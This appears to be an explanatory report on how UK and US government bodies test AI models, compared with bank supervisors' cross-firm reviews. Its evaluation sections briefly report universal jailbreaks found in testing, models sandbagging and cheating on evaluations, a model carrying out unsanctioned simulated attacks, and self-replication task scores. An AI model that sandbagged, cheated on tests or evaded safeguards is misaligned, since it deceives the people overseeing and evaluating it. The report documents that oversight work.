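# Cross-developer knowledge held by a single government AI evaluator

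## The government bodies that test AI models, and what they are given

Government AI evaluators are public bodies that test AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before release. Two of them, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models from competing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each evaluator therefore learns how these developers compare, which no developer can fully work out alone. This knowledge would help a government judge how fast the whole field is moving, but it would also be useful to a rival company, an investor or a foreign intelligence service. It is still undecided how many bodies should hold it and how much of it they should publish.

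### What an evaluation is

A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. To evaluate one, testers give it a set of tasks under fixed conditions and score what it does. In the simplest evaluations, testers ask the model hundreds of questions and a program marks the answers. In others, they give the model tools and a goal. According to a summary on its blog, the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven language models through two "cyber ranges", practice computer networks in which a model has to carry out a long series of attack steps.

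Testers also attack a model's safeguards, the measures that stop it from giving dangerous help. They look for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that the model answers when it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works on many different requests. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Adam Beaumont (2025), then AISI's director, reported that joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks.

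A test score is hard to interpret without knowing the conditions of the test. AISI found that raising the cap on how much computing an AI agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) may use changes its measured ability and how fast the leading models appear to be improving. In July 2026 it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Models may also "sandbag", or perform below their real ability during tests, and AISI has compared ten methods of detecting this. Two developers' published hacking scores are therefore directly comparable only if both companies used the same tasks, computing cap and checks for cheating. A single body that runs its own tests on both developers' models can keep these conditions the same.

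### What an evaluator receives and produces

The most important thing a developer gives an evaluator is pre-deployment access, or use of a model before its public release. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency. NIST's May 2026 press release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, mentions evaluations of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased when it was published. An evaluator can therefore know what a model can do before the developer's competitors have tried it.

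Developers also frequently give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. They do this because a model's refusal to help with a pathogen, for example, doesn't show how much it could help someone who got past the refusal. Testers can measure the underlying ability on the modified version and the strength of the protections on the ordinary one. Both results are sensitive, and more so together, because they show what the model could do for an attacker and how hard it is to make the model do it.

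Much less public detail is available about documents and contact with staff. The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes "privileged access" to developers' "development approaches" but doesn't specify which papers or meetings that covers. Some of its projects give some idea. Its partnership with Google DeepMind provides for shared data and joint publications, including on monitoring a model's written-out reasoning. In July 2026, AISI also described stress-testing the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own systems. Doing that work properly very likely requires learning a fair amount about how each company's monitoring operates.

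The developer gets feedback, ideally early enough to fix a weakness before launch, and officials get briefings. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), AISI's findings inform its dealings with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts. In the US, CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from different agencies, and evaluators from across government may take part in the tests, so "a single evaluator" can mean many people.

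AISI publishes a selection of its findings, including posts on individual models and a Frontier AI Trends Report, which drew on two years of its tests. It also publishes testing software that other researchers can use. On 30 November 2026 it published a letter that had briefed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on the growing risks of AI. Burnham had asked it to do so, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

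### The UK's AISI

Rishi Sunak's government launched AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time Sunak hosted the international AI Safety Summit. A speaker in a January 2026 parliamentary debate, republished by Parallel Parliament (2026), recalled that the institute's job was to test new types of AI before and after release. It took its present name in 2025.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself on its website as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It is therefore part of a ministry, not a regulator, and has no legal powers of its own over developers. Ministerial responsibilities have since moved. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Liam Byrne (2026) complained to AISI's director that a House of Commons committee had waited almost two months for an answer to its request to meet the institute. He copied in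 an AI minister who by then belonged to the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

AISI is well funded compared with similar bodies. DSIT (2025) gave AISI's budget as £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30. In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million, though HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not state over what period AISI will spend it. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, many from the companies whose models it tests.

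AISI had tested more than 30 models by December 2025. The total must be higher now, because in 2026 AISI has published or confirmed tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, several Anthropic models and at least three Chinese ones.

### The US CAISI

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up within NIST after a 2023 executive order on AI. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Its agreements with developers predate that change, and most of its work is still known by the name CAISI.

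CAISI is the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing, and its agreements allow for tests in classified environments. An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, though help from other agencies may stretch that somewhat. One director lasted only days in April 2026, his successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. The same report described a halt to publication and an informal reporting line to the White House.

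By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. The same model can go through several evaluations, so this total does not show that CAISI has tested more models than AISI, which has tested 30.

### Who has agreed to what

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US institute, the first formal agreements on the American side. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* outlined the terms. The institute would get access to major new models before and after release, research risks jointly with the companies, and give them feedback on possible safety improvements, working closely with the British institute. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that such memoranda are not legally binding.

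The Trump administration kept these arrangements but renegotiated them to fit the Commerce secretary's instructions and its own AI Action Plan. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson confirmed at the time that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

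British arrangements are less uniform. The UK government has broad memoranda with OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere, and all three include commitments to work with AISI. Google DeepMind and Microsoft have partnerships with the institute. A dash in the table marks a pair that these announcements don't mention.

| Developer | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Government memorandum covering work with AISI | August 2024, since renegotiated |
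| Anthropic | Government memorandum covering work with AISI | August 2024, since renegotiated |
| Google DeepMind | Research partnership, late 2025 | May 2026 |
| Microsoft | Partnership, May 2026 | May 2026 |
| xAI | — | May 2026 |
| Cohere | Government memorandum covering work with AISI | — |
| Meta | — | — |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (China) | — | — |

A dash does not prove that the evaluator has had no early access, because the list of developers that cooperate is partly secret. In a parliamentary question in January 2026, the government was asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had let AISI test their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to say, citing "commercial and security sensitivities" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

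The two evaluators agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share model access. Late that year, they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment.

None of the agreements includes a Chinese developer. Evaluators have to test Chinese models through the public service or, for "open-weight" models, by using the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which the developer posts for anyone to download. AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as open-weight models. CAISI has published an evaluation of DeepSeek, and in July 2026 the two bodies jointly assessed the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Having the weights lets an evaluator retrain a model to remove its safeguards without anyone's permission, but the evaluator gets them at the same time as everyone else.

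### Access is voluntary

No law requires a developer to give either evaluator a model before release. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group in Britain, has criticised AISI's reliance on company cooperation and called for a regulator able to compel access. In January 2026 Narayan was asked what the government could do to stop the release of a model that AISI thought might help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Narayan replied, in another answer on Parallel Parliament, that AI should be regulated where people use it, and pointed to existing sectoral laws.

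That question became a practical one in June. AISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models before their launch. In a House of Lords debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one peer said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards, including some that might let a user extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer wanted AISI to have a statutory power to delay such launches. The minister confirmed the tests but did not promise that power. By then the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw both models, using what another peer called an export control. A government can therefore sometimes block a model under other laws, but that power is different from a right to inspect models.

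American policy has remained formally voluntary. The White House finalised a framework for testing advanced models in August 2026. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics. In September, the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to the British government to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

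How a government evaluator handles results matters because a developer that comes to distrust the evaluator can stop sending it models, an option a bank does not have with its supervisor.

### Three kinds of knowledge

An evaluator can learn facts about a single model. For example, AISI found that GPT-5.5 could complete one of the institute's simulated cyber-attacks from start to finish. The developer can usually check such a fact itself, and may already have known it.

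A government evaluator can also learn how one developer's models change over time. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through software it depends on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI has all of those models and could, in principle, find the same trend.

Other facts appear only when someone compares developers. Suppose an evaluator sets the same hundred hacking tasks for the newest unreleased models of four companies, and the models solve 70, 68, 45 and 40 of them (invented numbers). The leading company can measure its own score, but it cannot know that a rival is two tasks behind, that the other two companies are far back, or that a single jailbreak works on all four models. Test results combined in this way, or "pooled results", mainly show the rank of the developers,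 the spread between them, the trend across the whole group, and the weaknesses they share.

Anyone willing to pay for the testing can obtain some of this knowledge, because released models are open to all customers. AISI has published comparisons that include such models. In mid-2026 it found that DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models (whose weights the developer keeps private) released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Outsiders cannot make the same comparison for unreleased models, or for versions with the safeguards off.

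The three kinds are also less distinct than they look. AISI's public summary on GPT-5.5 reports that it was the second model to finish the simulated attack, which means another developer's model had already finished it. Once one body has results from two developers on the same tasks, it also has the comparison, without any further testing.

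## How bank supervisors compare firms in horizontal reviews

Bank supervisors have held comparative knowledge of this kind for decades. In a horizontal review, they examine one practice or risk at many banks at once. They might ask how long each of a dozen banks could survive if customers started withdrawing their money, and then compare the answers. A bank can't make this comparison itself because it doesn't have access to its competitors' internal information.

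Bank regulators write the rules that banks must follow, such as a minimum level of capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses before anyone else loses theirs). Supervisors check inside each bank whether it obeys those rules, and look for dangers that the rules miss. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Tarullo (2026), a law professor who oversaw supervision at the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, until 2017, gives two reasons for supervising banks. First, outsiders can see from a bank's accounts how much it has lent against office buildings, but not how carefully it chose the borrowers. Second, a bank can move money into a riskier line of business much faster than most companies can change their products.

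### The people who make the comparisons

*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) is a detailed public account of this work by economists and officials at the New York Fed, one of the Fed's regional banks. It describes how the New York Fed organised its supervisors, using internal staffing data up to 2014. The New York Fed then had about 675 people in supervision. In early 2016 it oversaw twelve of the sixteen firms that the Fed considered most important to the financial system.

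Each of those firms had its own team of eight to 21 people. An average of nine specialists in particular risks, such as bad loans or a shortage of cash, worked alongside each team. The specialists reported to both the head of the bank's team and the head of their own risk department, so a specialist could know one bank in detail while belonging to a department that watched many. Staff with similar jobs on different teams also met weekly with colleagues from Washington and the other regional banks.

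Supervisors also moved between banks. The Fed required team heads to leave their teams within five years, and in practice they left after about 2.3 years. Rotation stops officials from adopting the outlook of the bank they watch. It also means a senior supervisor may have seen several competing banks from the inside.

This structure dates from 2011, when the New York Fed reorganised after the financial crisis to get a better view across firms. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that about half of the bank teams' work involves more than one firm. The share spent on formal programmes seems smaller. In time records for 2014, only 30 of the roughly 189 full-time staff working on the largest firms are recorded under horizontal work. The estimate of half presumably also includes comparisons that staff made during other projects.

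### From a question to a finding

Supervisors first choose what to examine. Every year, the supervisory team for each bank lists the main risks there, while risk specialists and analysts propose topics that cut across firms. A committee of senior Fed officials sets the final priorities for the largest firms, and the banks don't see the plan. Staff usually have more to examine than they have time for.

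Supervisors sometimes choose what to review in response to a scandal. Two bank lawyers, writing in Bank Director (2026), give the example of "robo-signing", in which mortgage companies' employees signed foreclosure papers in bulk without properly checking them. Federal agencies responded by examining foreclosure practices across the country's largest mortgage servicers. The lawyers add that some people might call that review politically driven.

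Next, examiners write to each bank to announce the examination and ask for information. They also write a "scope memo", which sets out the questions to answer and the procedures to follow. Using the same questions at every bank makes the answers comparable. The Fed already has some comparable data because banks file standardised reports, including details of when their assets and debts fall due. Supervisors can also demand any other report a bank produces.

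Examiners conduct interviews, read documents and make spot checks. They may test individual transactions to see whether staff followed the bank's own policies. They often ask several managers the same question, because inconsistent answers can be a sign of trouble. One specialist team may review all the banks, or each bank's usual team may review its own bank in a similar way. A single team probably applies the standard more evenly, but the usual teams know their banks better.

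Supervisors can compare banks most easily when the banks hold the same asset. Since 1977, federal agencies have jointly reviewed large loans that several banks share. If one bank treats such a loan as healthy and another expects to lose money on it, the banks must have judged the same borrower differently. For most other topics, supervisors have to decide how much of a difference between two banks reflects their different businesses. Senior staff and Fed-wide oversight groups therefore check the findings of a horizontal examination at each stage.

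Each bank then hears its own results at a closing meeting and receives a formal report. If examiners find a problem, they can issue a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a written demand that the bank fix it within a set time. Between January 2011 and November 2014, the New York Fed issued about 1,340 of these to its largest firms, plus 160 that were more urgent. It took only about 20 formal enforcement actions, which the Fed usually makes public, so most of what supervisors tell banks stays confidential.

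Supervisors can also pass lessons on to banks that had no problem of their own. Tarullo (2022), in *Bank Supervision and Administrative Law*, points out that supervisors can spread good risk management methods without revealing the commercial secrets of the bank that developed them. Knowing what banks do in practice also helps the Fed write better rules and see where a rule has stopped working.

In one such case, the first international capital rules required banks to hold capital against promises to lend that lasted more than a year, but not against shorter ones. Banks responded by making many promises that lasted just under a year. Tarullo recounts that two New York Fed supervisors noticed and described this pattern, which the public couldn't see. After the financial crisis, regulators imposed capital and liquidity charges on all committed credit lines. Some banks now reportedly offer "uncommitted"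 lines with an informal assurance that they will honour them, which again only someone inside the bank can detect.

### The capital reviews

The Fed's best-known horizontal programme is the Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review. The Fed uses it to assess whether each large bank would have enough capital to keep operating through a severe downturn, and whether the bank plans sensibly for one. The review covered 33 firms in 2016.

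The central tool of horizontal reviews is the stress test. Supervisors invent a bad but plausible scenario, such as a sharp rise in unemployment combined with a collapse in asset prices, and estimate what it would do to each bank's earnings and capital. In a hypothetical example, two banks both start with capital worth 12% of their risk-adjusted assets, but in the imagined recession one falls to 8% and the other to 5%. Applying the same test to both banks reveals a difference that their accounts did not show.

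Eisenbach and colleagues explain that the Fed could object to a bank's capital plan based on the results, and an objection restricted the bank's ability to pay dividends or buy back its shares. The review also fed into the bank's confidential rating. The Fed set these ratings for all the largest firms at the same time to keep them consistent, but it graded each firm on an absolute scale, so in principle every bank could get a good grade.

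Of the horizontal reviews described here, the Fed's stress test is the closest to an AI evaluation, because the supervisor designs one test and applies it to every bank. Large banks wanted to know more about the test in advance, and in December 2024 the Fed announced that it would invite public comment on the scenarios. Tarullo notes that this gives banks an early look at the test they will face. The Fed proposed further changes in October 2025. In a speech the following month, *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision*, Fed governor Michael Barr (2025) warned that these changes would give banks opportunities to game the process. An AI evaluator that publishes its tasks takes a similar risk, because developers can train their models on those tasks.

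### Whether supervisors learn anything that markets don't know

This work would be hard to justify if investors could reach the same conclusions from public data. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues tested this in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, using the Fed's ratings of bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. They built a statistical model to predict each rating from public information, then studied the cases where the examiner's rating differed from the prediction.

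Six financial ratios explained about 68% of the variation in supervisors' ratings. Using 29 variables from public filings raised this to 70%, and adding market data for publicly traded banks raised it only to 71%. An outsider with public data could therefore predict most of the variation in ratings. The remaining 30% or so reflects whatever private information the examiners had, mixed with their personal judgement.

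To separate private information from personal taste, the researchers looked at situations in which examiners probably had less private information. The gap between actual and predicted ratings was smaller in those situations, which shouldn't happen if it reflected only personal taste. It was about 15% smaller when the bank's headquarters was more than 50 miles from the Fed's office, 12% smaller when examiners worked off-site, and 20% smaller for publicly traded banks, about which outsiders already know more. This is fairly good evidence that access matters, though a distant examiner might also be more cautious about departing from the numbers.

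Ratings also depended on the examiner's personal judgement. An examiner who had graded other banks one grade more harshly in the past graded the next bank about a quarter of a grade more harshly, even after controlling for the bank's finances and usual rating. Examiners were also more lenient before crises and stricter afterwards. These findings support one argument for horizontal reviews, that looking at many banks together makes it easier to notice when one examiner is unusually harsh or lenient.

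The ratings also affected the banks. Banks that received a tougher grade than the model predicted had about 6% fewer assets and somewhat more capital a year later. Banks that received an unexpectedly lenient grade later had more bad loans. The study measured ratings of individual banks, so it doesn't show how much comparing banks adds to a good examination of each one.

Tarullo thinks the wider research shows that supervision has made banks safer, but doubts that it is effective enough. The main example is Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which failed in March 2023. At the end of 2022, 94% of its deposits were above the government insurance limit, compared with about 45% across the industry. SVB also held about twice the share of its assets in government-backed securities that similar banks did, and many of them were long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose.

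Comparing firms is useful only if somebody draws the right conclusion and acts on it. Anyone who compared Silicon Valley Bank with its peers could have seen that it was unusual. But its supervisors focused on how the bank managed the risk of running out of cash, and paid too little attention to how exposed it was. When the bank's own models produced bad results, it changed the models' assumptions, and the supervisors didn't respond quickly or forcefully.

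### When a comparison becomes an unwritten rule

Banks' main complaint is that examiners turn the best result in a review into a standard for everyone else. If a written rule required banks to be able to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals, and five banks could survive for 32, 34, 36, 40 and 60 days, all five would comply. An examiner who measured them against the best would still tell the other four to improve, in a confidential letter that nobody outside could challenge.

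Flowers (2025), in *Testimony of Sarah Flowers*, told a House of Representatives subcommittee in April 2025 that regional banks routinely report being held to the standards of the very largest banks in horizontal reviews. The banks say this undoes a 2018 law meant to fit the rules more closely to banks of different sizes. Flowers is a lawyer at the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for banks with more than $100 billion in US assets. Its members also report receiving "industry MRAs", demands that several banks get in almost identical words. Flowers argues that if the agencies want a new binding standard, they should publish a draft and invite comments, as the law requires for rules.

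The testimony also quotes Michelle Bowman, a Fed governor who later became vice chair for supervision. She said that horizontal reviews can encourage examiners to "grade on a curve", which "perversely punishes variation among bank practices" and discourages competition and innovation. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest banks, is less critical. Its *The urgency of making bank supervision focused efficient and supportive of stability* calls the reviews useful when done well, but objects to private guidance that in practice changes the rules.

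These complaints come mostly from interested parties, and because examinations are secret, it is hard for anyone else to count how often such things happen. The complaints are still plausible. Eisenbach and colleagues, who had no obvious reason to help the critics, list "peer practice" among the yardsticks examiners may use and explain that supervisors' idea of a sound practice comes partly from what they see across banks.

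Banks may also start to copy each other without being ordered to. The lawyers in Bank Director advise their clients to monitor their peers, study competitors' penalties and consider making the same corrections. That is sensible for one bank, but if every bank does it, they will probably become more alike.

Copying the best performer could also weaken the whole banking system while making each bank look safer, because a strategy that protects one bank can be dangerous when all of them use it. If every bank plans to raise cash in an emergency by selling the same kind of bond, the price will collapse when they all try to sell.

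Barr defends the reviews partly because they can reveal such patterns. Risks change faster than regulations, and a supervisor who compares banks can notice how trouble at one might spread to others. Barr also argues that comparisons make supervision fairer, because examiners must base their judgements on similar evidence. In his view, horizontal reviews "are not meant to impose rigid benchmarks" and should instead draw attention to weaknesses and good methods.

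That describes the purpose of the reviews, while the banks are complaining about how examiners use them, so both could be right. The Fed could keep comparing banks to find common risks but forbid examiners from requiring every bank to match the best one.

### The Federal Reserve changes its mind

In 2020 the Fed updated its rules on confidential supervisory information, which is legally protected, non-public material that supervisors create or obtain. During the consultation, a few respondents asked the Fed to let banks in the same horizontal review share their findings with each other. They argued that this would help banks improve and understand what supervisors wanted.

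The Fed refused to share the findings and gave its reasons in *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020). The findings might include market-sensitive information that competitors could misuse. Supervisors also judge each bank in light of its own business and risks, so advice to one bank might be wrong for another. The Fed did agree that the public should know something about the results, and pointed to its regular reports, which already included general themes from horizontal reviews.

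The worry about misapplied advice resembles an argument the banks' lobbyists made five years later. If a finding at one bank may not suit another, the best bank's practice is a poor standard for the rest.

Under Bowman, the Fed took up that criticism. *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Aiken and Williams, 2025), a memo sent to supervisors on 29 October 2025, gave new instructions on supervising the largest banks, along with other large and foreign ones. Staff should no longer conduct horizontal reviews of these banks unless the deputy director of supervision decides that the benefits to the banks' safety or to financial stability outweigh the costs. When a review goes ahead, examiners should measure banks against the Fed's expectations, not against the best practice in the group. They should also give the reviewed banks the results in confidence, "including comparisons across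 the in-scope institutions".

The Fed made the memo public on 18 November, according to the law firm Orrick's *Fed issues new supervisory principles* (2025). Barr gave the speech defending horizontal reviews the same day, and warned that severely limiting them would make it harder to deal with new problems. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) replaced the first memo on 21 April 2026, after a change of personnel, and kept all three instructions on horizontal reviews.

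The 2020 decision stopped banks from passing findings to each other. Under the new policy, the Fed itself gives banks a comparison, so the policy doesn't directly reverse that decision. But a bank that receives the comparison still learns something about its competitors, which is what worried the Fed in 2020. Neither memo explains why that risk has become acceptable or specifies whether the comparison should name the other banks. The US has only eight banks in the most important group, so they might be able to identify each other even without names.

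There is a good case for the change, however, because a bank that sees the comparison can check whether examiners treated it like the others and whether a demand rests on a real expectation or just on a rival's practice. The cost-benefit test is harder to assess. The memos don't set out how the deputy director should weigh a review's cost, which is fairly easy to estimate, against the value of finding an unknown danger. A strict reading could rule out the exploratory reviews that are most likely to find something new.

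By June 2026, according to Orrick (2026), Barr was listing reduced horizontal reviews and staff cuts among the ways supervision had weakened. The Fed had planned to shrink its supervision division in Washington by 30% by the end of 2026, so it would have had fewer people to carry out these reviews whatever its policy on them.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The basic method suits AI evaluation well, and in one way an evaluator's job is easier than a bank examiner's. The evaluator can run its own tests on the model the developer plans to sell, while bank examiners depend heavily on reports the bank has prepared. Sandbagging would reduce this advantage.

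The biggest difference between bank supervisors and AISI or CAISI is legal power. Under the Bank Holding Company Act, the Fed can demand information and issue orders. In 1966 Congress let federal agencies order banks to stop unsafe practices, and in 1978 it let them impose fines. A bank can't opt out of a horizontal review. Cooperation with AISI and CAISI is voluntary, so a developer with something to hide can stay away, and a comparison of the developers that take part may make the industry look safer than it is.

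One benefit of weaker powers is that an AI evaluator that praises one company's safeguards can't force the others to copy them, so the complaint about unwritten rules has less force. The complaint would become serious if a government made contracts or permission to launch a model depend on the model's ranking.

The 2016 capital review covered 33 banks, enough for supervisors to describe a typical result and recognise an outlier, whereas CAISI has announced agreements with five developers. In a group that small, one unusual model can change the average a great deal. Each developer also knows its own score, which makes it easier to guess whose scores the others are. Giving all five a confidential comparison, as the Fed now does for banks, would therefore reveal much more about each developer than the Fed's comparison reveals about each bank.

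Bank supervisors can also use standards that AI evaluators don't have. The law sets minimum capital levels, and the Fed publishes guidance on how banks should manage many of their risks. The Fed's new instruction to measure banks against expectations works only because such expectations exist. An evaluator can report that a model solved 70 of 100 hacking tasks, but neither British nor American law defines how many would be too many. Without an agreed limit, officials will be tempted to judge a model by comparing it with its rivals, which is what the Fed has just told its examiners to stop doing with banks.

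This is partly a difference of degree. As Tarullo points out, nobody can measure a bank's risk of failure directly, and Congress has never specified how safe banks should be. Capital is a stand-in for safety, just as a score on a set of hacking tasks is for the harm a model could do. Banking regulators have had much longer to argue about their measures, and have learned from many bank failures where those measures went wrong.

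Finally, AI models change faster than most of what bank supervisors measure. Banks can get into trouble quickly (SVB lost more than $40 billion of deposits in a single day), but the practices that horizontal reviews examine, such as how a bank plans its capital or checks its borrowers, usually last long enough for a yearly cycle to make sense. The MRAs that the New York Fed closed between 2011 and 2014 had taken an average of 1.4 years to resolve. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months on hacking tasks, so a year-long review could end up ranking models that their developers had already replaced.

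## The case for one evaluator that sees every developer's models

Developers, unlike banks, can refuse to take part, so people who want one body to hold every developer's results have to persuade the companies, as well as politicians, that comparing those results is worthwhile.

British officials have made most of this case in public. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding document, gives two main reasons for state testing. The first is that developers may test their own models, but those tests follow "no common standard in quality or consistency". The second is that only governments can test for dangers to national security, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge. The government also wanted to keep AI progress from surprising Britain and the rest of the world.

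The claim about national security is a little too strong. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, compares the safety policies that twelve developers have published. METR noted that every policy in its original 2024 study set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A company can't apply such a threshold without doing some testing of its own, though it probably lacks secret intelligence about what real attackers can already do.

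Ministers still argue that the government cannot rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own technology, as Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in October 2026 (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). In a speech on the same day, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, compared AISI's work to that of the factory inspectorate, which Britain created in 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The inspectorate started with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan used the comparison to argue that a state needs its own experts, though AISI, unlike the inspectorate, has no laws to enforce.

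AISI also has supporters outside the government. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) called AISI's work "invaluable" but warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) judged the institute "highly effective" in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

Developers have been less explicit. According to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the think tank CEPA, OpenAI's Sam Altman has called for a US-led forum to set standards, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has supported creating an American standards body. Their support for common standards doesn't mean they want one government office to hold their results alongside their rivals', but their companies have accepted such an arrangement in practice by working with both evaluators.

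Most of these statements are arguments for independent testing, which a government could do one company at a time without comparing the results. The case for comparison depends on what an evaluator can learn only by seeing several developers' results.

### One yardstick for every model

The best public evidence comes from the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, which covers more than 30 leading models. Except where a chart is marked otherwise, the institute ran each model on every task ten times and averaged the results, because a model can fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next.

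AISI's experiments show how much the test conditions matter. Testers usually put a model inside a "scaffold", software that lets it use tools and divide a job into steps. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points, although the model had not changed. The best scaffold also needed only about 13% as many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) to solve a quarter of the tasks. So if one company reported a score of 40% and another reported 50%, the difference could come entirely from their scaffolds.

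An evaluator that gives every developer's models the same test can still underestimate all of them. When the AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks hacking ability over time, it limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI acknowledges in its May 2026 update, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that this understates what the models can do. In some other tests it allows up to 100 million tokens, and it expects that even more would help. Recent models gain the most from extra tokens, so a different limit could change the size of the gap between two models, and perhaps their order.

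Developers also don't all give the AI Security Institute (AISI) the same access. Its paper *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) leaves GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of one analysis because AISI did not have full access to those models' reasoning. AISI did have the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview. It can set its own test conditions, but it has to negotiate access with each developer.

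### Trends across the industry

The UK government announced the Trends Report in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In that announcement, Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, said the institute's job is to "cut through speculation with rigorous science." The report's main finding is that models improved quickly in every area AISI tested.

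The clearest example is hacking. AISI sorts its tasks by the experience a person would need to do them. "Apprentice" tasks suit someone with one to three years of professional experience. The best models completed fewer than 9% of these tasks in late 2023 and just over 10% in early 2024. By 2025 they completed 50% on average. That year AISI tested the first model that could complete any of its expert tasks, which usually require at least ten years of experience.

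The AI Security Institute found similar changes elsewhere:

- **Software:** In late 2023 models almost never completed tasks that would take a person an hour or more (under 5% of the time). By mid-2025 they did so more than 40% of the time.
- **Biology:** On a private set of more than 280 open-ended questions, people with PhDs or similar experience scored 38%. The best models scored up to 60% higher than that, or about 61%.
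- **Self-replication:** AISI used 11 simplified versions of tasks a model would have to do to copy itself across the internet, such as buying computing power. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

These tests measure what models do under controlled conditions, so they may overstate how useful the models are in the real world. In one of AISI's practice networks, for example, models increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages but rarely the next two, though this has since changed.

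A single developer would struggle to draw these trend lines. It knows how its own models have improved, but the world's best model may come from one company in March and another in June. If the developer has had a disappointing year, its results will understate the whole field's progress.

The 2026 update shows how much the trend can change. AISI estimated how long each hacking task would take a human expert, then calculated the length of task a model could complete 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025, AISI estimated this length was doubling every eight months for the leading models. By February 2026, it had reduced the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024.

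If a model could handle 16-minute tasks and that length doubled every eight months, models a year later would handle tasks of about 45 minutes. If it doubled every 4.7 months, they would handle tasks of about 94 minutes, about twice as long. AISI warns that its curve describes past results and does not predict future ones.

Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above even the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend. It had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time, so the test had become too easy to measure either model properly.

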